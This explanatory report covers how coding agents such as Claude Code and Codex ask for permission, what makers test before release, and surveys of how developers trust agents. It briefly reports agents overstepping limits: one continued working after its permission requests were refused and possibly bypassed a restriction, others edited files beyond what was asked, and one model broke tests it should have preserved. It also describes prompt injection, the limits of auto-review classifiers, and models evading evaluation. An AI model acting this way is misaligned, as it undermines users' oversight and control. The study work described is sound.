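# What developers and users wrongly assume about pre-release safety checks of AI agents

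## How coding agents ask for permission and what is checked before release

A coding agent is an AI system that carries out software tasks for a user by editing files and running commands. Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex are two widely used examples. A coding agent often has much the same access as its user, including stored passwords or keys that it can use to reach other systems. Users choose how much the agent may do without asking, based partly on what they believe was checked before its release, and they can overestimate or underestimate those checks.

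### One task, step by step

Every coding agent combines a model with a harness. The model is the trained AI system that produces text and decisions, such as Claude Fable or GPT-6 Astra. The harness is the software around the model that gives it tools, memory, instructions and permission rules. Without a harness, a model can only return text. Raschka's *Components of A Coding Agent* describes an agent as a system that repeatedly calls the model inside an environment and feeds back what happened there.

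Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* uses the request "fix the failing tests" as its example. (A test is a short program that checks whether other code gives the right result.) The agent might run the tests, read the error output, find and read the relevant source files, edit them, and run the tests again. At each step the model picks the next action and writes it as a request, such as a command to run. The harness carries out the request and returns the result to the model. Nobody scripts the sequence in advance, so the model may try something quite different if the tests fail again.

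A permission prompt is the agent's request that the user allow or refuse one action. It appears after the model chooses the action and before the harness executes it. In Claude Code's Manual mode, according to Anthropic's *Permission modes*, the harness stops before most actions that edit files, run commands or reach the network. Reading files inside the project needs no approval. The repair above would therefore bring up at least one prompt for the edit, and one for each of the two test runs unless the user has already allowed that test command.

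Users can also restrict an agent by typing an instruction such as "leave the configuration folder alone", but this only influences what the model tries to do. According to Anthropic's documentation, Claude Code enforces the permission rules, not the model, so adding a deny rule to the settings changes what the harness allows. A typed instruction is also easier to lose, because in a long session the harness condenses the conversation into a summary that can omit early instructions.

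Claude Code saves a copy of each file before changing it, so the user can usually undo a bad edit. The copies cover only files, and Anthropic says the undo function cannot restore databases, deployments or other remote systems. Mistakes there count as destructive actions, which delete or damage data or systems, often irreversibly. Requests that sound harmless can lead to such actions. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5.2 System Card* (2025) gives the examples "clean the folder" and "reset the branch", since an agent may carry out either with a command that erases unsaved work.

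### From approving each action to approving none

Automatic approval is any setting that lets an agent act without the user deciding on each action. Some settings allow more than others. The table below shows how four of Claude Code's modes treat three actions when the user has added no rules. A forced push overwrites the shared history of a project's code, which may include colleagues' work.

| Mode | Running the tests | Editing a project file | Forced push |
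|---|---|---|---|
| Manual | User decides | User decides | User decides |
| Accept edits | User decides | Goes ahead | User decides |
| Auto | Second model decides | Goes ahead | Second model blocks it by default |
| Bypass permissions | Goes ahead | Goes ahead | Goes ahead |

In auto mode, the second model, which Anthropic calls a classifier, reviews commands before they run and blocks those that go beyond the user's request, target systems it does not recognize, or appear to result from hostile text the agent has read. Bypass mode removes nearly all of this review, and Anthropic advises using it only in an isolated environment where the agent cannot damage the host computer. In plan mode, the agent investigates and proposes changes but normally may not edit the source code until the user accepts the plan.

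Claude Code sessions in a terminal or the VS Code editor now start in auto mode. A user who installs the current version and keeps the default settings will usually see few permission prompts during an ordinary code fix. Anthropic warns that the mode "does not guarantee safety" and should not replace review of sensitive operations.

Codex relies more heavily on a sandbox, an enclosed environment that limits which files, networks and systems an agent can reach. OpenAI's *Sandbox* says that, by default, the agent may read files, edit those in the current project and run routine commands without asking. The limits also apply to any program the agent starts. The agent may therefore be able to repair a test without asking for permission if it needs nothing from outside the project. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* explains that the default sandbox blocks network access, so the agent has to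 ask before downloading a missing software package.

Permission settings determine whether an action starts, while a sandbox limits what the action can reach once it is running, which helps even when the user or the classifier has approved something foolish. Anthropic cautions that commands inside Claude Code's sandbox can still delete the folder the agent is working in. A developer who keeps the only copy of a week's work there could lose it, even though the sandbox protects the rest of the computer. Anthropic also cautions that, by default, the agent may retry a sandboxed command outside the sandbox, subject to whatever approval the current mode requires.

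OpenAI added its own automated review in April 2026. When the main agent asks to act outside its sandbox, a separate reviewer agent answers in the user's place. Users previously had to choose between frequent interruptions and a full-access mode with little oversight, according to *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026). OpenAI's *Auto-review* describes the setting as "a reviewer swap, not a permission grant", because the sandbox's limits stay the same. If the reviewer refuses, the main agent must look for a safer approach or go back to the user.

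OpenAI's *权限* ("Permissions") lists the current options as "ask for approval", automatic review and full access. OpenAI recommends starting with "ask for approval" for most tasks, and users of its desktop app must enable the other two in the settings before selecting them. Claude Code starts with software reviewing the riskier actions, while OpenAI's app starts with a person reviewing whatever falls outside the sandbox.

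### What makers check before release

A pre-release check is any test or review of a model or agent made before the public can use it. Makers report these checks in a system card, a document they write about their own model or agent that describes its tests and safeguards at release. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, dated September 1, is more than 200 pages long, and Anthropic ran most of the tests in it in-house. Version 5.2 followed in November. Judging by the blogger Mowshowitz's outline of its card in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026), the main kinds of check have stayed the same.

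Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that Fable and Mythos are the same underlying model with different safeguards. Fable has strong barriers against misuse in biology and cybersecurity and is open to everyone, while approved organizations can apply for Mythos. For the September card, Anthropic tested whichever version suited the question and noted which one it used. Readers who want to know how the public version behaves therefore have to check the label on each result.

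Capability tests measure what a model can do, including what it could do if misused. In one cybersecurity test, OpenAI gave the model a Linux computer with common hacking tools and asked it to break into deliberately vulnerable programs and recover hidden text. A high score on a test like this is a reason for concern. The same card can also include tests of ordinary usefulness, such as skill at repairing software, where a high score is good news.

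The dangerous capabilities matter most for a company's release framework, its written policy on which test results call for which safeguards before release. Anthropic's is the Responsible Scaling Policy and OpenAI's is the Preparedness Framework. In the *International AI Safety Report*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) counted twelve companies that published or updated such a framework in 2025. They add that most efforts to manage these risks remain voluntary, although a few jurisdictions have begun to make some practices legally required.

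Refusal tests put harmful requests to the model and record whether it declines. Anthropic tests both single requests and longer conversations, and includes harmless requests on sensitive subjects to see whether the model refuses too much. It also tests whether people can use Claude Code itself maliciously. OpenAI's tests include jailbreaks, which are prompts worded to get around a refusal. Users of coding agents may learn little from these tests. OpenAI says it does not consider its conversational refusal tests representative of the real risks of a model built for coding. A model that refuses every request for malware could still delete the wrong folder while carrying out a harmless request, such as fixing a failing test.

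Prompt injection tests come closer to that developer's situation. A prompt injection is instructions that someone hides in material an agent reads, such as a web page or a comment in somebody else's code, to make the agent act against its user. The tests measure whether the agent obeys the hidden text. Anthropic reports separate tests for coding, operating a computer and browsing the web, and brings in outside specialists to attempt their own attacks.

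Tests of unwanted actions check whether an agent does something nobody asked for, even with no attacker present. OpenAI noticed that its coding models were more likely to attempt destructive actions when they came across changes the user had made mid-task, so it built a test to measure whether a model leaves those changes intact. Anthropic runs an automated audit of its model's behavior across many situations and monitors the model during internal use. Of all the checks, these are the most relevant to how many permission prompts a user can safely give up.

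Organizations other than the model's maker do some of the testing. These outside testers include the UK AI Security Institute, which is part of the British government, and the research organizations METR and Apollo Research. Their work helps check whether someone else would find the same things in the same model, which the maker cannot do alone. Anthropic gives its outside testers different versions of a model, some with training against harmful behavior and some without, and uses their findings in its risk assessments and launch decisions.

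### Calibrated trust and five assumptions

Calibrated trust is trust that matches how reliable a system is for a particular use. Most of the difficulty is in judging reliability for that particular use. Suppose an agent has repaired tests for a developer for months without trouble, and the developer then turns off every prompt and gives it the password to the company's live database. That is too much trust, because those months are evidence about file edits, which the developer could always undo, while a deleted database table may be impossible to recover.

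Another developer might run the agent on a disposable copy of the code, in a sandbox without network access, and still insist on approving every command. That is too little trust, because the worst likely outcome is a ruined copy. The constant interruptions also create a risk, which OpenAI calls approval fatigue, that people who must click "allow" fifty times in an afternoon will stop reading what they allow. OpenAI also observes that a user who runs an agent in a sandbox is trusting the enforced limits as well as the agent's intentions.

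Five assumptions could lead users to trust an agent too much or too little. These are hypotheses, and there is little direct evidence about who holds them. It also matters whether a survey measured a belief, one person stated it, or an observer inferred it from what people let their agents do. Distrust can be just as mistaken as too much trust, since a user may wrongly assume that nobody tested the agent.

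1. Practitioners know what their agent does. They would need to know which actions run without a prompt, what the agent can reach and what they can undo. The answers change with updates. Someone who learned Claude Code when it started in Manual mode may now have a classifier in the place where they expect a question, although the program does display a notice the first time this happens.

2. The product was tested, and not only its model. The same model can run in several harnesses, with different tools and different rules, and a harness receives updates of its own. A system card may describe the sandbox around a model, as OpenAI's addendum does for Codex. A description of a safeguard is still some way short of a test of it.

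3. Good results mean safe behavior in the user's own setting. A test environment does not contain the user's passwords, half-finished changes or badly labeled folders. Bengio and colleagues add a further reason for caution: models now more often distinguish tests from real use, and exploit loopholes in the tests, so dangerous capabilities could escape notice before release.

4. An independent body approved the release. New medicines and aircraft need such approval, and a reader who finds a government institute named in a system card might conclude that AI models do too. Testing a model and having the power to stop its release are separate roles, and the presence of an outside tester establishes only the testing.

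5. The maker's automatic approval catches dangerous actions. For this to hold, the reviewing software has to see the action, have enough context to judge it, and judge it correctly. The opening condition already fails for some actions by design, since Claude Code's auto mode lets most edits inside the project folder go ahead without sending them to the classifier.

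## What practitioners say they know about their agents

Researchers have looked more directly at the first assumption, that practitioners know what their agent does, than at the other four. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners between June and August 2026 and then surveyed 115. They studied how well people understand their agents and how they decide which requests to allow. The answers also give some idea of how strongly trust in a tool or its maker affects those decisions.

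### Who took part

The researchers recruited interviewees from their professional contacts, choosing them for variety in role, experience and country. Even so, nine of the 18 worked in Sweden, where three of the five researchers also work, and 13 worked for companies with more than 500 employees. Twelve used Claude Code and four used Codex. The interviews usually lasted 30 to 45 minutes and covered what people used agents for, how well they understood an agent's actions on their computer, and how they responded to permission requests.

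The researchers turned recurring interview answers into multiple-choice options for the survey. They sent it to industry contacts, posted it on social media and Reddit, and asked interviewees to pass it on. People who volunteer for an unpaid survey about agents probably think about permissions more than most, and Salerno and colleagues accept that their sample may lean toward users with strong opinions about them.

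Partway through, respondents had to say whether they had noticed agents asking for permission. The eight who answered no skipped the rest, leaving 107 people who answered the permission questions. More answers from those eight would have been interesting, since a person who has turned off every prompt might never see one.

All of these answers are self-reported; the researchers did not watch anyone work or examine approval logs. In the survey, 70.1% said they paid close attention to permissions, but only 47.7% said they read permission requests carefully. Some people may check the file name, as 31.8% said they did, ignore the rest of the request, and still consider that close attention. A manager who saw only the 70.1% figure would probably overestimate how thoroughly developers check requests.

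### Confidence and doubt

Of the 115 survey respondents, 73.0% said they fully understood how their agent behaves, 24.3% said they partly understood it, and one said they did not understand it at all. By contrast, almost half of the 18 interviewees described partial understanding or none. One said they understood the output and "only observable things". Another knew some of the principles of machine learning but could not say what the code editor was doing in the background.

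The difference could have several causes. The survey respondents were more experienced, with 43.5% having worked in IT for at least 11 years, compared with two of the 18 interviewees. It is also easier to select "full" on a survey than to defend that answer through half an hour of questions. Salerno and colleagues warn that people usually overestimate their own understanding, and that the two groups' answers are not directly comparable. It seems safest to treat the 73.0% as a measure of confidence.

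Of the same 115 people, 62.6% expressed doubt about actions that agents claimed to be taking. The two groups are large enough that at least 41 people must have both claimed full understanding and expressed this doubt. The two answers are compatible if "understanding" means being able to work out afterward what the agent did. Most respondents seem to work this way, since 73.9% said they reviewed the agent's changes by hand and 67.0% said they checked its logs or the reasoning it displays as it works.

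Checking afterward works well for a code edit, because the edit stays on the screen, but less well for anything that leaves no visible trace. One interviewee could not tell what subagents (extra agents that the main agent starts to handle parts of a job) were doing. Another had seen the displayed reasoning disappear once the final answer arrived. Of those who answered the later questions, 42.1% said they sometimes skipped available reasoning or stopped reading it early because of time, fatigue or its length. Only 27.1% called agents transparent without qualification, while 62.6% called them partly or conditionally transparent.

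One interviewee had a more troubling experience while debugging with Codex in a mode where the agent was supposed to ask first. After the interviewee refused several requests, the agent eventually stopped asking and carried on with the work. Agents look for another way to do a task when a user refuses a request, and that way may be acceptable, but the interviewee could not tell whether the agent had done this or bypassed a restriction. A developer in that position does not know whether refusing had any effect, and may not be able to find out by reading the finished code.

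Other surprises came from agents doing more than users had asked. One interviewee gave an agent access to a whole workspace and asked it to change one project, but it changed others too. Another found that an agent with full permission sometimes created extra files and edited the project's README, the file that introduces the code to readers. Both agents stayed within what the settings allowed. The users knew which folders the agents could reach but wrongly expected them to change only the part they had mentioned.

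### What people allow and what they refuse

The table below gives the survey's main results on permission decisions, as shares of the 107 people who answered those questions. Root access, which users often get through the `sudo` command, gives a program control over the whole computer.

| Request or circumstance | Respondents' answer | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The agent will only read | More likely to allow | 98.1% |
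| The environment is controlled or isolated | More likely to allow | 82.2% |
| The access has clear bounds | More likely to allow | 81.3% |
| They trust the tool or vendor, from experience or reputation | More likely to allow | 57.0% |
| Safeguards limit risky actions | More likely to allow | 55.1% |
| The agent wants to delete files | Less likely to allow | 69.2% |
| The request does not fit the task | Less likely to allow | 67.3% |
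| Sensitive data | Would never allow | 61.7% |
| Email or other personal information | Would never allow | 58.9% |
| Root or sudo access | Would never allow | 56.1% |
| Deletion | Would never allow | 23.4% |

Trust in the tool or its vendor mattered to more than half of the respondents, but isolation and clear bounds mattered to many more. This order makes sense because a sandbox still contains the agent if the user has misjudged the vendor.

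The firm refusals suggest that these developers do not simply approve whatever appears. One interviewee ruled out anything that used sudo. Another became wary of deletion after an agent working in a confined environment asked to delete the C drive, which normally holds the operating system on a Windows computer. This person now asks the agent for a reason before any deletion and, if the reason is good, prefers to do it by hand. Backups and Git, which keeps earlier versions of a project's files, help developers recover from some of the mistakes that get through.

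Some people may have allowed more than they realize. Almost everyone was comfortable with an agent that only reads, and most would never let one see sensitive data. But Claude Code reads project files without asking, even in Manual mode, so a developer who says "never" about sensitive data could be using an agent that has already opened a file of passwords in the project folder.

A third of respondents (33.6%) also said they had become less careful about permission requests over time. Salerno and colleagues think the true share is probably higher, since people were judging themselves. One interviewee worried about permissions at first but "stopped caring" after seeing similar requests again and again. In the survey, 20.6% approved requests by default, which Salerno and colleagues liken to a report that Claude Code users accept 93% of permission prompts. Another interviewee, however, had grown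 more cautious after reading horror stories about agents, and 22.4% of respondents refused blanket permissions and wanted the agent to ask each time.

People can repeatedly approve an agent's work without trusting the agent. An interviewee with three hours left before a deadline described generating the code without reading it, testing that it worked, and shipping it. That person may have had a low opinion of the agent but no time to review the code. Salerno and colleagues similarly warn companies that want to learn a user's preferences from past clicks that repeated approval may reflect fatigue or delivery pressure.

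### What trust in a vendor leaves open

Salerno and colleagues did not ask practitioners what checks they believe took place before their agent's release, so the study does not show how many think the maker tested the whole product, an outside tester examined it, or a government approved it.

The 57.0% who were more likely to grant access when they trusted "the tool or vendor" come closest to claiming knowledge of their agents, but that survey option combined different reasons for trust. Both a developer who had used Codex for six months without trouble and a newcomer who had only heard good things about OpenAI could choose it. In the interviews, two people said their willingness grew with experience of particular agents or models. One pointed to the vendor's reputation and to safeguards around dangerous operations. Others trusted the agent more because they worked in a controlled environment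 or their employer had put protections in place.

The 57.0% figure supports the view that many people look beyond the individual request when they decide. Two developers could see the same command in the same folder and answer differently because one of them trusts the maker. That trust could rest partly on a belief about testing, perhaps a feeling that a large company would not release something dangerous. It could equally come from the number of colleagues who use the tool, or from the employer's decision to buy it. Citing the figure as evidence that developers overestimate pre-release checks means guessing why they answered as they did.

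The same caution applies to distrust. Someone who refuses to give an agent root access may still believe it was tested. Many developers would also refuse it to a new colleague, because limiting access is ordinary security practice.

The survey's options came from recurring themes in the interviews, and the options the paper reports do not include pre-release testing. This is a weak hint that practitioners may rarely think about such testing when they decide on a permission. But the researchers left out some interview findings to keep the survey short, and their interview questions were about using agents, so the subject may have had little chance to come up.

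### The search for a direct measure

No published study appears to have asked developers what vetting they think their coding agent went through. A fairly cheap survey could show users a list of possible checks, ask which ones their agent's maker carried out, include "don't know" as an answer, and compare the results with the system card. Until someone does this, the evidence has to come from research on related questions.

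In *AI Failures in the Eyes of the Downstream Developer*, Gao, Zahedi and colleagues (2025) interviewed 16 practitioners and surveyed 86 who build software around models that somebody else trained. They compared the concerns they heard with 874 cases in the AI Incident Database, a collection of harms and near-harms from AI systems already in use. They found that developers were generally well aware of what could go wrong, including leaked data and misuse, but often took inadequate precautions when preparing a project and selecting a model. Practice varied widely because developers lacked concrete guidelines.

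These developers dealt with possible failures partly by relying on external parties and resources. Some reliance is unavoidable, since few companies can train their own model or retest somebody else's from scratch. But a maker's account of its tests would be most useful during model selection, where Gao and colleagues found developers' own checks weak. Developers also complained of poor documentation, so some may have looked for such an account and found little. The study applies only loosely to coding agents, because its participants were putting models into their own products, often from open collections such as Hugging Face. Their reliance on an outside source also does not show what they thought that source had checked.

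The closest evidence to a direct answer comes from the public rather than developers. *Public Attitudes Towards AI Assurance* (2024), a report by Thinks Insight & Strategy for a UK government unit, describes online focus groups with 35 members of the public, who each attended two sessions a week apart. None had heard the term "AI assurance", which means measuring and communicating whether an AI system is trustworthy, so they reasoned from products they knew. They supposed that AI, like cars, is tested in a controlled environment before the public can use it. They also assumed that somebody inspects AI products, as Ofsted inspects schools in England and the Financial Conduct Authority regulates financial firms, but they could not say who the inspectors were or what they looked for.

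Participants had little interest in the details and mostly relied on brand names, recommendations and whether a product looked well made. One man said that if he bought a phone from Apple, he would not even think about whether to trust it. But participants wanted an independent, expert body to check AI, and said that checks by a profit-making developer alone would not be trustworthy. Someone who assumes that such inspectors exist, and would not trust a product without them, could be badly misled about a product that only its maker has tested.

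These focus groups are reasonable evidence that some people vaguely believe AI is officially inspected, but 35 participants are too few to estimate how common the belief is. Participants were also discussing AI in general, with examples such as self-driving cars and unlocking a phone by face recognition, and some may have formed the belief only when a researcher raised the subject. Nobody has checked whether developers know better or carry over the same expectations from cars and banks.

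In *PrivWeb* (2025), users of agents that operate a computer through its screen were generally unsure what the agents did with their data. One participant thought people put more weight on a company's reputation, built up over time. Another had not read the privacy policies and suspected the company of deceiving users. That suspicion may have been correct, but it was no better informed than the other participant's trust in reputation.

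Larger polls mostly ask what people want. Verasight's *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (2026) reports that 89% of US adults support independent review before deployment. Global Government Forum's *Great public expectations* reports that 89% of 1,928 UK adults polled agreed that AI products should not be sold or put into service until proved safe. Neither figure shows whether people think such a review already happens. A respondent might support review because they think there is none, or because they assume it already happens.

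*Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence* (Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues, 2025) reports that 90% of Australian respondents did not know of any law, regulation or policy on AI in their country, and only 30% thought current laws and safeguards were adequate. This is some evidence against widespread faith in official protection, at least in Australia, which was among the more skeptical countries in the study. But people who know of no AI law can still assume that companies test their products, and the published results do not cover whether they do.

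### Distrusting the code and trusting the company

There is far more evidence on whether developers trust what AI produces. The largest recent source is the *Developer Survey 2026* (2026) from Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers. Of its 30,903 respondents, 14,304 answered a question about how far they trust the output of AI tools or agents in their work. Of these, 48.0% trusted it when they could easily verify it. Another 16.3% trusted it for low-risk tasks only, and the same share trusted it for many tasks but not for important decisions. Only 6.6% trusted it for many tasks including important decisions, and 12.3% did not trust it for most tasks.

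Stack Overflow combines everyone with some level of trust into a total of more than 87%, and calls this a huge increase from 31% the year before. The comparison is unfair because the two surveys asked different questions. The 2025 survey measured trust in the accuracy of AI tools, and ADTmag's *Stack Overflow Survey* (2026) reports that 46% actively distrusted it while 33% trusted it. The 2026 question offered conditional answers, so a developer who distrusted AI's accuracy in 2025 could choose "when I can easily verify the output" in 2026 without having changed their mind, and Stack Overflow would now count them as trusting.

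Some of the change may be real, since 62% of respondents in 2026 felt favorable toward using AI tools. Still, roughly three-quarters of those who answered the trust question wanted easy verification, kept AI to low-risk work, or did not trust it for most tasks. How people use the tools also suggests caution. According to Stack Overflow's *The results of the 2026 Developer Survey are here!* (2026), 67% of those who develop with AI use it to generate code in areas they already know, and only 20% use it to deploy, operate or troubleshoot production systems, the live systems that customers depend on. The 20% figure may be low partly because not every developer runs a live system.

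Developers are wary of AI output, but they can still overestimate the checks behind it, because judging whether code is right is different from judging how a company behaves. A developer may expect Claude to make mistakes in every long function it writes, and also take it for granted that Anthropic would never release an agent that might wipe a disk. The developer's opinion of the code comes from daily experience, but the assumption about Anthropic may come from no experience at all, because most users have never seen their agent do anything of the kind.

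Users can also read and run the code an agent writes, and discard it if it is bad. This work is tedious, and in *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), a survey of 203 users of coding agents, only 2% said they generally did not find reviewing challenging. Users have no comparable way to check how a company tested its model. They can either read what the company has published or rely on its reputation, and relying on reputation takes no time. Someone might therefore spend an hour reviewing a hundred lines of generated code without ever wondering what testing the agent's maker did before release.

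One person interviewed by Salerno and colleagues said, "I trust the tool, but that doesn't mean it does what it claims to". This person trusted the agent despite worrying about which files it might be opening, and its displayed reasoning did not make that easy to follow.

Many people also distrust AI companies. The University of Queensland (2026) reported that only 23% of Australians trust technology companies to ensure AI safety. Some developers share this distrust. In *Concerns beyond the accuracy of AI output*, Storer (2025) interviewed eight professionals for the software research program DORA, and five worried that AI companies might train models on their internal data. Some of them had business licenses whose terms ruled this out. One did not believe the promise because so much depended on how the company worded its terms. A developer who distrusts contract terms for this reason may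 well distrust system cards too, and give too little credit to tests that did take place.

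## What the makers of thirty agents disclose

A developer who knows that a company tests its models may assume that the company also tested the agent it sells. Nobody has measured how common this assumption is, but public documents show how often a developer could confirm it. For *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, Staufer, Feng and colleagues recorded what the makers of 30 prominent agents had disclosed by December 31, 2025. They found no results from the maker's own safety tests for 25 of the 30 agents.

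### How the researchers chose and described the agents

The researchers used AI research tools to find 95 candidates and checked them against three sets of criteria. An agent had to work with little supervision, pursue broad goals, change things outside the conversation and adapt to different tasks. It also needed some sign of influence, such as 10,000 searches or a developer worth at least $1 billion. And it had to be a public, general-purpose product usable without software engineering skills.

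The general-purpose rule excluded products made only for coding, such as GitHub Copilot. Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, was a candidate but is not among the final 30. Claude Code, Codex and Google's Gemini CLI are included because they can do other kinds of work by writing and running code. These three are among the 12 chat products on the list. The other 18 are five browser agents, which mostly operate websites for the user, and 13 enterprise platforms, where companies set up agents for work such as sales and customer support.

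The researchers filled in 45 fields for each agent, or 1,350 in total. Eight of the fields concern safety and testing: guardrails against harmful actions, sandboxing, the risks the maker evaluated, its own safety tests, outside testing, benchmark scores, rewards for reporting security flaws, and known incidents. A second researcher reviewed every entry. The researchers used only public information and ran no experiments. They were told not to count a test of the underlying model alone as a test of the agent.

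Makers had four weeks to correct their entries. According to the AI Agent Index's *Further Details*, 23% responded, but the researchers received substantive comments on only four of the 30 agents. The other entries could therefore still contain mistakes that their makers didn't correct.

### What the makers had published

Makers were more willing to describe their general policies than to publish test results, as the table shows.

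| What the maker had made public | Agents, out of 30 |
|---|---|
| A program for reporting security flaws | 18 |
| A company-wide safety or trust framework | 15 |
| Scores on capability benchmarks | 9 |
| A sandbox or similar isolation | 9 |
| Results of internal safety tests | 5 |
| A system card specific to the agent | 4 |

The researchers found no information about outside testing for 23 of the 30 agents. They name only Claude, ChatGPT and Codex as having documented third-party testing. The entries for the other four probably contain less information. Claude Code's entry, for example, refers only to a benchmark from the security company Gray Swan in the system card of a model that Claude Code can run.

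Staufer and colleagues judged 13 agents to have the highest levels of autonomy, but the makers of only four of them disclosed any safety evaluation of the agent itself. In a February 2026 University of Cambridge press release, *Most AI bots lack basic safety disclosures, study finds*, Staufer said that many developers "tick the AI safety box" by concentrating on the underlying model.

The final paper and the AI Agent Index website both list 227 fields with no public information, so this report uses that figure rather than the press release's 198. Safety fields make up less than a fifth of the Index, but 135 of the 240 were empty, which is more than half of all the gaps. Enterprise platforms had the largest share of empty safety fields, at 66%, followed by browser agents at 60% and chat products at 44%. Claude Code was the only agent with information in all eight safety fields, while Manus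 and Moonshot AI's agent each had information in one.

### Four system cards, or perhaps two

Staufer and colleagues list four agents as having their own system cards: ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI Codex, Claude Code and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use. That count is generous, because elsewhere in the paper they describe only ChatGPT Agent and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use as having dedicated cards. Gemini 2.5 Computer Use also has no entry under that name among the 30 agents. The Google products listed there are Gemini, Gemini CLI and Gemini Enterprise.

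Claude Code's entry points to the system card for a model, Claude Opus 4.5. That card includes relevant tests in a section on the misuse of agents, but a buyer looking for a report on Claude Code as a product would have to find them in a document about the model. Users can also choose which Claude model runs in Claude Code, and the relevant card changes with that choice.

The large makers have kept publishing since the Index closed. Anthropic's cards of September and November 2026 replace the one in the Index, and the September card includes tests of Claude Code itself. OpenAI has described the reviewer agent it added to Codex in April. Google's card for Gemini 3.1 Pro compares the model's safety results with those of Gemini 3 Pro, according to *Silent Updates* (2026), though this card again covers a model rather than an agent.

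Parts of the Index are also out of date. According to Claude Code's entry, users must approve file edits and commands. That was the default in 2025, before auto mode replaced it. Someone relying on the entry today would expect approval prompts that no longer appear.

### Why a tested model is not a tested product

The same model can be harmless in one product and dangerous in another. If it can only read a project, it can suggest a harmful change to the company's database but can't make it. If another product gives it the database password and lets it run commands without asking, it could make that change and delete customer records. The instructions a product adds and the information it carries over from earlier sessions can also change what the model tries to do.

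In *The Illusion of Evaluation*, Palia, Gully and Brooks (2026) argue that a product may share a weakness with the model it is built on but fail at a different rate from the one measured for the model. They work at Microsoft and base their argument on earlier research and their experience of evaluating such products, not on an experiment. They give the example of a coding agent that completes the requested change but also modifies files it had no permission to touch. A test that checked only whether the new code worked would record this as a success.

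A product can also be safer than its model. *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness* (2026) cites preliminary OpenAI experiments that measured how readily a model broke into computer systems outside its task. The rate of break-ins could fall more than 100-fold when the model ran with a production harness and instructions instead of the research setup. This was one evaluation, but it shows that an alarming result for a model may greatly overstate the danger of the product.

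The largest controlled comparison, *Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026), found smaller effects on average. Gringras ran 60,112 tests on six models, on their own and inside three simple harnesses. Two of the harnesses changed the average safety score by less than one percentage point. The third, which split each question into parts and gave them to separate copies of the model, lowered it by 7.3 points.

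These averages hid large differences between models. On a test of sycophancy, or telling people what they want to hear, the splitting harness lowered Claude Opus 4.6's score by 16.8 points and raised Llama 4's by 18.8. Some of this difference may come from the measurement rather than the models' behavior, because the harness often dropped the answer options from multiple-choice questions. None of the tests involved deleting files or using passwords, so the results do not carry over to coding agents. They do support Gringras's conclusion that each configuration needs its own test.

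*The Harness Is the Model* (2026) reports a similar pattern for four models that had to follow a bank's conduct rules. One version of Qwen handled 93.6% of cases correctly in a harness with a reviewer, but 82.1% when it had to search for the policy. A version of DeepSeek scored about the same across five harnesses. With 156 cases for each combination of model and harness, the evidence that harnesses affect models differently is suggestive but not conclusive.

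*Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026) tested agents on 58 series of requests to change software, and its results are the closest to everyday coding. Moving a model from the basic harness to a new one left its pass or fail verdict unchanged in 67% to 90% of the series. The exception was GLM-5.3-Flash, which broke tests it was supposed to preserve in 26% of series with the basic harness and 36% to 62% with the others. A developer who saw only the basic result would have underestimated how often this model damages working code.

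A maker therefore cannot assume that a new harness will have a large effect or none, and the effect is hard to predict without testing. *Do AI-for-Science Agents Preserve Model Safety?* (2026) reports that safety behavior changed when researchers put unchanged models into scientific agents, but they do not yet know which parts of the harness caused the change.

### Two products that run on OpenAI's models

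The table shows what a buyer could learn from the Index's case studies about two products that run on OpenAI's models. OpenAI's own ChatGPT Agent can browse websites and run commands for a user. Breeze, from the customer-management software company HubSpot, lets businesses set up agents that work with their customer records. These two are the closest match in the Index to a pair like Codex and a code editor that runs on another company's model, because the Index leaves out coding-only products.

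| Buyer's question | ChatGPT Agent | HubSpot Breeze |
|---|---|---|
| Who makes the model? | OpenAI, which also makes the agent | OpenAI; HubSpot's software selects the model |
| What tests does the maker describe? | Tests for misuse, jailbreaks, false statements, fairness, weapons and hacking risks, and autonomy | An outside firm's attempt to break into the system, with no methods or results |
| Where does the agent act? | On a virtual computer with limited network access | Mainly in the customer's databases and business tools |
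| When does a person approve actions? | Before sensitive steps, such as paying | By default, but agents that start automatically can run without approval |

A business that buys Breeze can also read OpenAI's card for the model, which may show how well the model refuses harmful requests. The card cannot show whether a Breeze agent would overwrite the wrong customer's record, because OpenAI does not control how HubSpot and its customers set up the agent. Staufer and colleagues point out that the business using Breeze cannot inspect the model, and that HubSpot cannot foresee every use. The business and HubSpot could each reasonably assume that the other had done the checks missing from OpenAI's card.

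HubSpot does list compliance certifications, including SOC 2, an audit of how a company protects data. The researchers found compliance standards for all but five of the 30 agents. These certifications help buyers decide whether to trust a company with customer data, but they don't show that anyone tested the agent's behavior.

Someone choosing a coding product built on Claude or GPT can ask its maker which version of the harness it tested, which tools and permission settings were active, and whether the agent damaged anything. The model's card may describe the model's skill at hacking and its resistance to prompt injection, but only the product's maker can answer those questions.

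### Plug-ins and tool servers

Users change the product again when they connect it to other tools or data. Twenty of the 30 agents support the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard from Anthropic for making these connections. A developer might use it to connect a coding agent to a tool server, a program that gives the agent access to the company's bug reports or database. The maker may have tested the agent thoroughly, but never with that server.

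Palia and colleagues give a related example. A model that does well on prompt injection tests may still reveal secrets when it is used in an assistant that can search a company's files and send email. Each new connection can bring in hostile text or give the agent another way to send information out.

The Index contains little information on whether makers check these additions. One of its 45 fields covers support for MCP and similar standards, but none records whether anyone vets the servers that users connect. Staufer and colleagues do note that OpenAI, Perplexity and HubSpot, whose products they examined most closely, all have limited control over what happens between their agents and outside tools.

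An official-looking marketplace can also carry unsafe software. Cursor's *An update on our recent security incident*, published on November 13, 2026, describes a malicious copy of Anthropic's Claude Code extension that appeared in Cursor's own extension marketplace. Cursor traced the attack to an access key it had issued to another company, Fireworks. It said the vast majority of customers were unaffected and that it was improving its security. A developer who installed the copy might have believed that Anthropic's tests applied to it, because it looked like an Anthropic product.

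### Undisclosed tests and missing tests

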